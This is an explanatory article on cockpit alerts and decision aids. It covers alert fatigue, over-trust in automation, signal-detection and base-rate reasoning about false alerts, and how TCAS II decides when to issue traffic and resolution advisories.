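# Alerts and Decision Aids for Pilots and Operators of Increasingly Autonomous Aircraft: Alert Fatigue and Over-Trust

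## What do alerts and decision aids do for a pilot or remote operator?

A crew cannot watch every engine reading, every nearby aircraft and the ground below at once, so aircraft carry systems that monitor these things and signal when one needs attention. An alert is any signal meant to draw an operator's attention to a hazard or an abnormal state, such as a light, a line of text, a tone, a spoken word or a shaking control column. A decision aid also recommends what to do. In older airliners each alert had its own lamp. Newer ones combine displays, sounds and vibration, according to *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers seeking approval for an alerting system.

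As aircraft do more of the flying themselves, pilots and remote operators depend more on alerts and decision aids to know when to step in. After many false alarms, they may respond slowly to a real one. They may also stop checking automation that nearly always works.

*Alerts and Cues on the Flight Deck* (Berman, Kochan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes alerts from cues, which carry information but are not designed to catch the crew's attention. Examples of cues are the smell of smoke and a needle at an odd value on a gauge that does not change colour.

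### From sensor to crew action

Suppose an airliner is descending too low through cloud towards an airport among hills. Its terrain warning system takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and its height above the ground from a radio altimeter. A computer projects the flight path forward and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. The system gives no alert while the path clears the ground by the required margin. When the margin shrinks, it gives a caution. If the aircraft keeps descending, a voice says "Pull up" and the same words appear on each pilot's main flight display. The FAA guidance calls for the voice to repeat until the danger has passed, with no way for the crew to cancel it. It advises against a tone of panic, which crews from different cultures may misread.

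In *Analysis of alerting system failures in commercial aviation accidents*, NASA researcher Mumaw (2017) divides the pilots' response to an alert into five steps: noticing it, understanding what has changed and how urgent it is, finding the right action, ranking that action against other tasks, and carrying it out. The spoken warning "Pull up" gives both the meaning and the action, so the crew need no checklist. The pilot at the controls disconnects the autopilot, applies full thrust and raises the nose, and the voice stops once the path is clear. A hydraulic fault unfolds more slowly. A message appears, one pilot reads it, and both pilots work through a written procedure.

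US certification rules rank alerts by how soon the crew must know and how soon they must act. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), which governs large transport aeroplanes, there are three levels:

| Level | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red |
| Caution | Immediate | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Needed, though not at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

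Advisories cannot be green because green usually indicates a normal condition. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, so the terrain warning has both a voice and a display.

### The main systems

Central alerting displays collect messages about failures in the aircraft's own equipment on one screen that both pilots can see. Boeing calls its version EICAS and Airbus calls its ECAM. Mumaw dates EICAS to the 757 and 767 of the early 1980s, after alerts had multiplied across the previous generation of cockpits. These displays also combine related messages, so when an engine stops, one message can replace the separate generator, hydraulic and air-supply messages that would otherwise appear together.

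Alerts about the flight path were developed outside that scheme, and Mumaw found them still poorly integrated. The stall warning shakes the control column when the wing is close to losing lift. The terrain warning system guards against flying into the ground. TCAS II, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, issues traffic advisories, which prompt the crew to look for a nearby aircraft, and resolution advisories, which give them a manoeuvre to fly.

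Air traffic controllers have conflict alerts, which mark aircraft on the radar display when they are getting too close to each other. The counterpart for drones is a detect-and-avoid system, which uses sensors, alerts and guidance to let a remote pilot keep the drone clear of other aircraft.

### Alerting, advising and acting

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human used to do. This definition covers even a warning light, which replaces a pilot watching a gauge. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. An encounter between two airliners involves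 all four stages.

| Stage | What the equipment does | What remains for the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | TCAS II interrogates the other aircraft's transponder | Judging the danger, choosing and acting |
| Analysing it | It estimates how soon the two will be close and gives a traffic advisory | Looking for the aircraft and preparing to act |
| Choosing | It gives a resolution advisory, such as "Climb" | Flying the manoeuvre |
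| Acting | On some airliners the autopilot flies the manoeuvre | Watching, and taking over if it goes wrong |

A plain alert acquires and analyses information, then warns the pilot that something is wrong and leaves the pilot to work out the remedy. A decision aid also chooses a remedy, and automation that acts by itself carries it out as well. Some equipment doesn't fit neatly into one category. A stall warning that shakes the control column is close to a pure alert, because the pilot has to remember to lower the nose. "Pull up" is both an alert and a decision aid, because it warns of danger and gives the response. As equipment takes on more of these stages, the crew have less to work out under pressure, but also less opportunity to catch a mistake before it affects the aircraft's movement.

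### False alerts, nuisance alerts and misses

An alerting system uses imperfect sensors to classify a situation as hazardous or not. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) uses the standard names for the four possible outcomes. A hit is an alert for a real hazard, and a correct rejection is silence when there is none. A miss is a real hazard that triggers no alert. A false alarm, or false alert, is an alert when the condition it reports does not exist.

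The FAA guidance defines a false alert more narrowly, as one caused by a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. A system that is working properly will still give needless alerts if it responds to weak evidence, and a count based on the FAA definition leaves those out. Berman and colleagues keep the FAA's term for malfunctions and add "false positive alert" for any alert that occurs when its underlying condition is absent. The broader term is more useful for studying how people react, because a pilot who has interrupted a task for a needless alert is unlikely to care whether a sensor failed.

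A nuisance alert is correct by the system's own rules but of no use to the operator at that moment. For example, if a crew deliberately lands with an unusual flap setting, a ground proximity system may still warn about the flaps. Designers handle predictable cases with inhibits, which are rules that silence an alert in set conditions. Some inhibits are automatic. In an example from Berman and colleagues, the caution light for an air-conditioning fault stays off during take-off once the aircraft passes 80 knots, because a distraction at that speed is more dangerous than the fault. Other inhibits are manual, such as a switch that the crew sets before the unusual landing. When no alert appears, there may be no problem, the system may have missed one, or an inhibit may be silencing the alert.

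The rates of misses and false alerts depend partly on the alert threshold, the level of evidence at which the system alerts. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alerts. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) note in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* that designers have generally set it low, accepting many more false alerts than misses.

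### Compliance and reliance

Trust in an alerting system consists of two habits. Compliance is taking the action an alert calls for, and reliance is assuming that all is well when there is no alert. Suppose a light warns of carburettor ice, which can stop a piston engine. A pilot complies by turning on the carburettor heat as soon as the light comes on, and relies on the light by never looking for signs of ice while it is off.

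The distinction came from a laboratory experiment. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a visual detection task that resembled running a production plant, with a warning indicator that was informative in some conditions and worthless in others. The students only partly adjusted to the worthless indicator and kept responding to it until the end of the experiment. Meyer suggested that trust in warnings might have these two dimensions, and included them in a general analysis in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

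Relying on alerts is not in itself a mistake. Berman and colleagues describe an ideal "dark and quiet" flight deck, with no lights or sounds while every system works normally. This design encourages pilots to take the absence of alerts as a sign that the systems are working. It frees their attention for flying, which is much of the reason for having alerts.

Wickens and colleagues measured both habits by tracking where people looked. Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for camouflaged targets and watched gauges on which ten failures occurred. One group had no alerts for the failures, another had an alert sound that was always right, and two had a sound that was 60 per cent reliable. Of these last two groups, one had three false alerts and one miss, and the other had three misses and one false alert.

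During quiet stretches, pilots with the perfect alert spent 5.7 per cent of their looking time on the gauges. Those with the miss-prone alert spent 18.6 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for pilots with no alert. The pilots with the miss-prone alert had stopped relying on silence to mean that all was well, which left them less attention for the target search. When an alert sounded during a busy stretch, pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alert looked at the gauges in about four seconds, while pilots used to false alerts took 16 seconds. This last group had stopped complying with the alerts, and in busy stretches they detected only 42 per cent of the failures, compared with 92 per cent for pilots with no alert. The evidence for the slow response is stronger than the evidence on looking time, because each group had only about ten people and some of the differences in looking time were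 not statistically significant.

In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, false alerts harmed both compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (trusting the aid when it is silent), while misses appeared to affect only reliance. The 32 undergraduates in the study kept a cursor on a moving target while monitoring a gauge that was hard to read. One group's aid caught every failure but gave 32 false alerts in 80 trials. Because it never missed a failure, these students had no need to check the gauge while the aid was silent. They evidently checked anyway, because their tracking in the silent periods was clearly worse than that of students with a perfect aid.

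That result may not fully apply to flying. The students knew which kind of error to expect, and half the trials contained a real failure. Line pilots aren't told what to expect and may go years without encountering a missed hazard. In an example with invented numbers, a crew makes 1,000 approaches to a hilly airport in an aircraft with an older ground proximity system, a type that Mumaw reports failed to detect rising terrain in some situations. The system sounds on 20 approaches, and 19 of those alerts are false or nuisance alerts. It stays silent on the other 980, including one where the aircraft is too low. The crew learn that nearly all alerts are wrong and that they can nearly always trust silence, so they finish what they are doing before reacting to an alert and don't cross-check their height without one. Both habits are consistent with their experience, but the crew will react late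 to the one true alert and will not check their height on the one approach where the system misses the hazard.

### The names of the failures

Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many false or nuisance alerts. Laboratory researchers call it the cry-wolf effect. According to FAA guidance, frequent false or nuisance alerts add to workload and reduce the crew's confidence in the alerts, and the crew may then ignore a real one.

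Over-trust is trusting automation more than its performance warrants, and it shows up in people's behavior as complacency and automation bias. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, links complacency to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is using a decision aid's output in place of one's own search for evidence. It leads to omission errors, when the person misses a problem that the aid also missed, and to commission errors, when the person follows wrong advice.

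In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people interact with automation into four kinds: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much. Disuse is neglecting or under-using it, and they named false alarms as a common cause. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate whatever they can without considering the effect on human performance, and leave the operator to do the rest. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefits.

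Alert fatigue tends to lead to disuse, and over-trust to misuse. Parasuraman and Riley's fourth category, abuse, covers designers' decisions. They argued that systems often produce many false alarms because whoever set the alert threshold did not account for the base rate, meaning how often the hazard occurs among the situations the system examines. An operator who ignores such a system may be responding sensibly to a badly chosen threshold.

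### What "increasingly autonomous" covers

Increasingly autonomous aircraft differ in the work they leave to a person. In a modern airliner, the autopilot and flight computers fly most of the route while two pilots on board mainly monitor. These pilots can still feel a vibration, smell smoke and look out of the window. A drone pilot sits on the ground and gets only the cues that sensors and a data link deliver, so an alert may be the only sign of trouble.

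One person may also supervise several aircraft. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, simulated this job with 131 participants to test how time on task and the automation's reliability affected accuracy in surveillance tasks and dependence on automation. The operator has to keep switching between subtasks, and while they attend to one aircraft, only alerts can draw their attention to the others.

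AI assistants, the newest decision aids, take in alerts, flight data and procedures and offer a diagnosis or a plan, sometimes in conversation. Like older aids, they help with analysing a situation and choosing what to do, but they cover a much wider range of situations. A resolution advisory calls for one of a few manoeuvres that every airline pilot has practised, whereas an assistant may give advice that the pilot has never heard before and has to judge on the spot.

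## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is good?

Most alerts are false because the hazards they report are rare. A detector examines thousands of harmless situations for each dangerous one, so even a small error rate on the harmless ones produces more false alerts than there are hazards. Signal detection theory provides the tools for calculating how many false alerts to expect. Hansman's *Information & Signal Detection Theory* notes that the theory began as a way of setting thresholds for radar.

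### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a detector looks for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. It combines its measurements of each encounter into a score, which is higher the more the encounter resembles a conflict. Real conflicts tend to score higher than harmless encounters, but sensor noise and unpredictable flying make the two ranges overlap. The detector alerts when the score passes a threshold, and each encounter ends as a hit, a miss, a false alert or a correct silence.

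Sensitivity is how well the measurements separate the two groups. If both follow a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Researchers call it d′ ("d-prime") and calculate it from two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A detector that guesses has a d′ of zero. One that catches 99 per cent of conflicts and alerts on 1 per cent of harmless encounters has a d′ of 2.33 − (−2.33), or about 4.7.

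Moving the threshold trades misses against false alerts but leaves d′ unchanged. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the hit rate against the false-alert rate at every possible threshold. *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues* (Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari, 2002) reproduces such a curve for the ground proximity warning system in steep terrain. The threshold used on the Boeing 767 gave a fairly high false-alarm rate, but a stricter one would have missed more terrain. Only better sensors or better predictions can reduce both kinds of error at once.

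Signal detection theory usually treats every event as either a hazard or not. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) relaxes that assumption. Under US rules, two aircraft at the same height are in conflict at 5 nautical miles apart, but a pass at 5.1 miles is hardly different. The fuzzy version gives both the danger and the alert a strength between 0 and 1. An encounter with a danger of 0.8 and an alert of 0.9 counts as 0.8 of a hit, 0.1 of a false alert and 0.1 of a correct silence. So some of the alerts that a yes-or-no count records as false are close passes that a pilot might well want to know about. The yes-or-no version is still enough to show how the rarity of hazards affects the share of alerts that are false.

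### The base-rate calculation

Suppose the detector with the 99 per cent hit rate and 1 per cent false-alert rate examines a million encounters, of which 1 in 10,000 is a real conflict.

| | Real conflicts | Harmless encounters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector classifies 99 per cent of encounters correctly, yet only about 1 in 100 of its alerts is true. When it gives no alert, it is wrong about once in a million encounters.

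Bayes' rule gives the share of true alerts for any detector. With p for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alert rate:

share of alerts that are true = hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)]

The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value, which Getty, Swets and colleagues used in 1995 to describe how believable an alarm is to the person hearing it. Improving an already high hit rate barely changes this value. Catching all 100 conflicts instead of 99 would add only one true alert to the 10,098 alerts. For half the alerts to be true, the 999,900 harmless encounters could produce only 99 false alerts, to match the 99 hits. That is a false-alert rate of about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundredth of the original rate and roughly equal to the base rate of conflicts.

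Raising the threshold could achieve this, but with d′ still at 4.7, the hit rate would drop to about 81 per cent, so the detector would miss about 19 conflicts in every 100 instead of one. Achieving it while keeping the 99 per cent hit rate would require a d′ of about 6.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument about collision warnings for cars in 1997, and Parasuraman and Hancock restated it in a chapter of *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). Their example was a system with a sensitivity (d′) of 5, a hit rate of 99.2 per cent and a false-alert rate of 0.5 per cent. With one impending collision per 1,000 events, 1 alert in 6 is true, and with one per 10,000, only 1 alert in 50 is. If the designer lowers the threshold to catch 99.9 per cent of collisions at the rate of one per 10,000, the share of alerts that are true falls to 1 in 286.

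Runway incursions are rare. US airports with control towers recorded 1,369 in about 266 million take-offs and landings between 1997 and 2000, or roughly 5 per million. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari imagined a detector that misses 1 incursion in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 harmless take-offs or landings. In a million take-offs and landings, it would give 1,005 alerts, 5 of them true. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold would still leave 100 false alerts alongside the 5 true ones.

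They also report estimates for a real tool that helps controllers find conflict-free routes for cruising aircraft. At most 18 per cent of its alerts would be true, across base rates from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 and three figures for the tool's false-alarm rate. That is far better than the runway example, mainly because conflicts between planned routes are much more common than runway incursions.

### Choosing the threshold

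A low share of true alerts doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. A miss may cost hundreds of lives and a false alert a few seconds of attention, so it can be worth accepting many false alerts to avoid one miss. The usual formula weighs the two costs. At any level of evidence, silence risks the cost of a miss and an alert risks the cost of a false alert. The detector should alert once the expected cost of silence is higher, which happens when

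likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alert ÷ cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be in a real conflict than in a harmless encounter. The first bracket is the odds against the hazard. An alert should therefore require stronger evidence when the hazard is rare, and weaker evidence when a miss would do more harm. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) apply the same kind of reasoning to software that looks for computer break-ins, combining ROC curves with costs to find the best setting.

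The table applies the formula to the detector with a d′ of 4.7 and a base rate of 1 in 10,000. The costs are invented.

| Cost of a miss, in false alerts | Likelihood ratio needed | Conflicts caught | Harmless encounters that trigger an alert | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 91% | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99.95% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 900 |

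The middle row is the detector from the worked example. Its many false alerts are the best available result if a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alert. Someone who thinks a miss is a million times as bad should accept even more of them.

Designers usually choose low thresholds for this reason, as Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). The way they model the hazard can also bias a system toward alerting. In *Performance Evaluation of Evasion Maneuvers for Parallel Approach Collision Avoidance*, Winder and Kuchar (2000) studied a NASA system for aircraft landing side by side on parallel runways. Its designers could represent each aircraft as larger than it is, and assume that a straying aircraft would take the most dangerous of several possible paths. Both choices reduce misses but add false alerts. A pilot who swerves for a false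 alert may hit an aircraft that would have passed safely, so these choices are worthwhile only if they prevent more collisions than they cause.

The consequences of an alerting error also change during a flight. Hansman notes that a false engine-fire alert is especially harmful during take-off. The inhibit that silences the alert during that phase in effect raises the threshold so high that no evidence can reach it.

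Parasuraman and Hancock proposed instead that the designer first choose the lowest acceptable share of true alerts, which they thought should be above half, and then work back to the threshold. For a system with a d′ of 5 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, making 80 per cent of alerts true requires a threshold set at a likelihood ratio of at least 181. At that setting, the system would miss about 7 hazards in 100. This keeps the alerts credible, but few regulators would be likely to accept that many misses for mid-air collisions. Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari acknowledge that the increase in misses may be unacceptable in some applications.

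### Looking further ahead

A hazard alert is a prediction, and predictions get less accurate the further ahead they are made. In an example from Hansman's lecture, an aircraft's speed along its track is uncertain by 15 knots. After two minutes its position is uncertain by half a nautical mile, and after 20 minutes by five miles, which equals the separation standard. An alert 20 minutes ahead leaves time for a gentle change of course, but many of the encounters it flags would have resolved themselves. Waiting until a few seconds before the encounter would make the alert almost certainly right, but it may then come too late to be useful.

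Lengthening the look-ahead time does more harm than lowering the threshold, because it makes conflicts and harmless encounters look more alike, which reduces d′ itself. Wickens and Colcombe expected this problem with cockpit traffic displays that help pilots plan around other aircraft, because planning needs a longer look-ahead than last-minute collision avoidance. One compromise is to alert in stages. The terrain warning systems in Hansman's lecture give a caution about 45 seconds ahead and a "Pull up" warning at about 22 seconds.

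An ordinary ROC curve counts a correct alert as a hit even if it comes too late for the crew to escape. *A unified methodology for the evaluation of hazard alerting systems* (Kuchar, 1995) introduced the system operating characteristic to deal with this. It plots the probability that an alert succeeds (no collision follows it) against the probability that it is unnecessary (no collision would have happened without it). To calculate both, the analyst has to model the sensors, the pilot's reaction time and the escape manoeuvre as well as the detector.

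*Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes* (Winder and Kuchar, 2004) traces the curve for one flight that will end in a collision unless something changes. An early alert lies at the top right, because escape is easy but the alert is probably unnecessary. As the system waits, the point moves left because the alert is more likely to be needed. If the system waits too long, escape becomes impossible and the point drops to the bottom left. The ideal is the top left corner, where the alert is certain to be needed and to work. On the diagonal, a collision is equally likely with or without the alert, and below it the alert makes a collision more likely.

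In the parallel-runway study, the benefit of an alert depended heavily on the escape manoeuvre that followed. Winder and Kuchar simulated runways 2,500 feet apart and pilots who reacted in two seconds, and tested two manoeuvres with the same alert settings. The alerts gave a clear safety benefit when pilots climbed while turning away. When pilots only climbed, there were about 40 times as many collisions in encounters with a straying aircraft, and the results were hard to distinguish from those with no alerts. These figures come from a model of how aircraft stray, so the difference between the manoeuvres is more reliable than the exact ratio.

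An alerting system can instead wait for as long as escape remains safe. *Generalized Philosophy of Alerting with Applications for Parallel Approach Collision Prevention* (Winder and Kuchar, 2000) describes an MIT design that alerts only when the chance of a collision during the escape manoeuvre reaches 1 in 1,000. This fixes the level of safety but gives up direct control over false alarms, because the escape manoeuvre can become that risky even when no collision is coming.

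Unnecessary alerts are also hard to count in service. Once a crew has turned away, nobody can observe what would have happened if they had flown on, so analysts often estimate the rate by simulation. Whether an alert seems false also depends on what the operator already knows. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, point out that a controller who has already dealt with a conflict will regard the alert as false, while a controller who had missed it will regard the same alert as valid.

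### Setting the threshold for the detector and the person together

The cost formula treats each alert as a separate event, so it counts only the attention a false alert takes at the time. But if people respond more slowly or less often after many false alerts, each one also reduces the value of later true alerts.

In the first two rows of the cost table, the detector catches 99 conflicts in a million encounters at the lower threshold and gives about 10,000 alerts. At the higher threshold, it catches 91 and gives about 550 alerts. If operators acted in time on 80 per cent of true alerts when alerts were frequent and 98 per cent when they were rare (both rates are invented), the lower threshold would prevent 79 conflicts and the higher one 89. The higher threshold would remain better until operators acted in time on about 90 per cent of true alerts at the lower one. The choice of threshold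 therefore depends on how operators respond as well as on the detector's error rates.

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) models a detector and a human as two noisy observers of the same process, with partly correlated errors. The detector alerts, and the human may then examine the data and confirm or reject the alert. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the detector the best balance of hits and false alarms. The paper shows that this threshold does not give the best performance for the pair, because their joint performance depends heavily on how the human divides attention between the alerts and other work. Wickens and Colcombe summarise the analysis as showing that the pair may outperform the human alone only when the detector's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

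Not every threshold should go up. In Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, a setting that produced four false alerts for each miss improved student pilots' accuracy. But about half the encounters in those experiments were real conflicts, a far higher base rate than any crew meets in flight.

Even with the best threshold, there is a limit to what a simple alert can add. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give an approximation for the highest sensitivity the pair can reach:

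d′ of the pair ≈ √(H² + A² − 0.3HA)

If the human's sensitivity alone (H) and the aid's (A) are both 2, the pair can reach about 2.6. To get there, the human has to use the alert as evidence without simply obeying it, requiring less evidence of danger after an alert and more when the aid is silent. This adjustment takes time and attention because the human has to check the data. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommended setting the detector's threshold to suit the operator's workload, so a setting that suits a quiet shift may be wrong for a busy one.

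## How does a collision-avoidance system decide when to alert?

TCAS II uses fixed rules to balance missed threats against needless alerts. It estimates how many seconds remain until two aircraft are closest, and alerts when that number falls below a limit. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table computed during development to compare the expected penalty for alerting with the expected penalty for not alerting.

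### Measuring the time to closest approach

About once a second, TCAS II sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft. Their transponders, which also answer air traffic control radar, reply with each aircraft's height. TCAS II calculates the distance to each aircraft from the delay before the reply, and the closing speed from how that distance changes. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) gives the example of a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet that collided over Brazil in 2006, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft carried TCAS II, but the Embraer's crew did not know that their transponder had stopped working.

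The time estimate, called tau, goes back to a 1956 proposal by the American scientist John Morrel:

tau = distance ÷ closing speed

A limit set in seconds gives the pilot the same time to react to a fast jet as to a light aircraft, because the jet triggers the alert from further away. But the formula fails when two aircraft drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 30 knots, a limit of 25 seconds would produce no alert until they were 0.21 nautical miles apart, and a slight turn could then bring them together in much less than 25 seconds. TCAS II therefore uses a modified version:

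modified tau = (distance − D² ÷ distance) ÷ closing speed

D is a minimum distance. At that distance, the numerator is zero, so a closing aircraft meets the time limit however slow its approach. With D at 0.55 miles, the slow encounter meets the 25-second limit at 0.66 miles. Adding D makes almost no difference at high closing speeds.

The limits vary with altitude, according to *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a US Federal Aviation Administration booklet that explains the logic to pilots and controllers. The limits are shorter at low altitude, where traffic is denser and looking further ahead would produce more needless alerts.

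| Height of own aircraft (feet) | Traffic advisory (seconds) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | D for resolution advisory (nautical miles) | Height difference that counts as close (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 above ground | 20 | None | None | None |
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 | 15 | 0.20 | 600 |
| 2,350 above ground to 5,000 | 30 | 20 | 0.35 | 600 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 40 | 25 | 0.55 | 600 |
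| 10,000–20,000 | 45 | 30 | 0.80 | 600 |
| 20,000–42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 700 |
| Over 42,000 | 48 | 35 | 1.10 | 800 |

The other aircraft must also pass a height test. It passes if the height difference is already below the figure in the last column, or if the two aircraft will reach the same height within the time limit. A resolution advisory normally requires the other aircraft to pass both tests in the same second.

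### One encounter in numbers

Suppose two airliners fly level towards each other at a combined 480 knots. One is at 9,000 feet, and an error has put the other only 200 feet higher. When the aircraft are 5.4 nautical miles apart, about 41 seconds before they would pass, the crew of the lower one hear "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber on their display. This is the traffic advisory, and the crew must not manoeuvre yet.

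The resolution advisory comes at 3.4 miles, with about 26 seconds left. TCAS II first chooses a direction by calculating the vertical gap that a climb and a descent would each leave. It assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then changes the vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. That moves the aircraft about 480 feet in the time available. A descent would leave 680 feet, whereas a climb would cross the other aircraft's height and leave only 280. The required gap at this altitude is 350 feet, so the system chooses the descent.

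The system then picks the gentlest manoeuvre that achieves the required gap. Staying level would leave only 200 feet, so the crew hear "Descend, descend". The pilot disconnects the autopilot and follows the vertical speed shown on the instruments. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the manoeuvre instead.

The lower aircraft sends a message that prevents the upper aircraft's TCAS II from choosing a descent. If the upper aircraft gives a resolution advisory, it must therefore be to climb or to stop descending. Occasionally both systems choose the same direction at the same moment, and the aircraft with the higher transponder address then reverses its advisory.

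TCAS II repeats the calculation every second. It can call for a faster descent, reverse the advised direction if the other aircraft moves the wrong way, or weaken the advisory to "Level off" once the gap is wide enough. When the danger has passed, the crew hear "Clear of conflict" and return to their assigned altitude.

### Why safe flights trigger advisories

TCAS II does not receive the altitude a controller has assigned or the one the crew have set on the autopilot. Its designers deliberately left this information out so that the system would still work if the controller or the navigation equipment was wrong. As a result, it cannot distinguish an aircraft that is about to level off from one that is about to climb into another's path.

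Suppose an airliner is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute to its assigned height of 30,000 feet, and another is flying level directly above at 31,000. The climbing aircraft reaches the 35-second limit when it is 1,750 feet below the other, still 750 feet short of its assigned height. It receives an advisory even though both crews are doing exactly what the controller asked. At 1,500 feet per minute, it would not reach the limit until it was 875 feet below the other aircraft, and it levels off 1,000 feet below. International guidance therefore recommends reducing vertical speed to 1,500 feet per minute or less for the last 1,000 feet when other traffic is near the next level.

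Some legal procedures conflict with the thresholds more directly. In the United States, two aircraft in visual conditions may pass 500 feet apart vertically, but below 20,000 feet TCAS II treats anything under 600 feet as close. In *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) sorted more than four years of US resolution advisories by situation. Most occurred in normal, safe operations. Encounters with this 500-foot separation accounted for 51 per cent, aircraft circling near airports for 15 per cent, approaches to parallel runways for 12 per cent, and aircraft that a controller was keeping 1,000 feet apart for 6 per cent.

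In Europe, more than two-thirds of resolution advisories begin while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must provide, according to EUROCONTROL. That figure doesn't by itself show that the alerts are needless, because an advisory is supposed to come before the aircraft get close. International standards class an advisory as a nuisance if the aircraft would have stayed far enough apart without the system. Above 10,000 feet, this means they would never have been within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically of each other at the same time. Only later analysis of the flight data can establish this reliably, so the rules require pilots to follow the advisory even if it seems unnecessary.

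Designers have added two rules that remove some of these false and nuisance alerts without shortening the warning for every encounter. One suppresses an advisory when the aircraft will clearly pass far enough apart horizontally. The other gives an aircraft in level flight a shorter time limit for the height test, so that an aircraft climbing or descending towards it has more time to level off.

### Why advisories stop near the ground

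TCAS II shuts down in stages as the aircraft descends, because near the ground a descent to avoid another aircraft could end in a crash, and any alert could distract the crew at a critical moment.

| Height above ground | What TCAS II suppresses |
|---|---|
| Below 1,550 feet | Advisories to descend faster |
| Below 1,100 feet | All advisories to descend |
| Below 1,000 feet | All resolution advisories |
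| Below 500 feet | The voice for traffic advisories |

Each limit shifts by 100 feet depending on whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, so that an alert does not switch on and off repeatedly over hilly ground. Warnings about terrain and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) also take priority, so TCAS II gives only traffic advisories while either is active and for ten seconds afterwards.

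These inhibits reduce protection against collision in order to lower the risk of hitting the ground or distracting the pilots. This tradeoff mattered in the January 2025 collision near Washington, which happened below the height at which resolution advisories stop.

### Why the advisory overrides the controller

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. TCAS II issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, unaware of either advisory, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. They obeyed him while the Boeing's crew followed its TCAS II advisory, and the two aircraft collided as both descended, killing all 71 people on board.

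The danger arose because the two crews followed different sources. Either instruction might have worked if both crews had followed the same one. TCAS II coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres, but a controller usually learns of an advisory only when a pilot reports it, and may by then have given an instruction that would cancel it out. Pilots therefore have to follow the advisory and tell the controller "Unable, TCAS RA". Once a crew report an advisory, the controller must not try to change the flight path of the aircraft involved. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings still take priority over TCAS II.

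A crew might also ignore an advisory because they think they can see the other aircraft and judge that it will pass safely. The FAA booklet allows this if the pilots have definitely identified the aircraft and can ensure separation. The stricter international rules that EUROCONTROL describes require the crew to respond even in clear weather, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the stricter rule is better justified, because the crew may have identified the wrong aircraft and the right one may already be moving in response to its own advisory.

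Überlingen also exposed a flaw in the logic. The version of TCAS II on both aircraft could reverse an advisory, but not when the two aircraft climbed or descended together while staying within 100 feet of each other vertically. Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that reversing the Boeing's advisory to a climb would have prevented the collision. Investigators found eight more such encounters in European airspace in the following five years. Version 7.1, published in 2008, detects this situation and can reverse the advisory for the crew who are complying.

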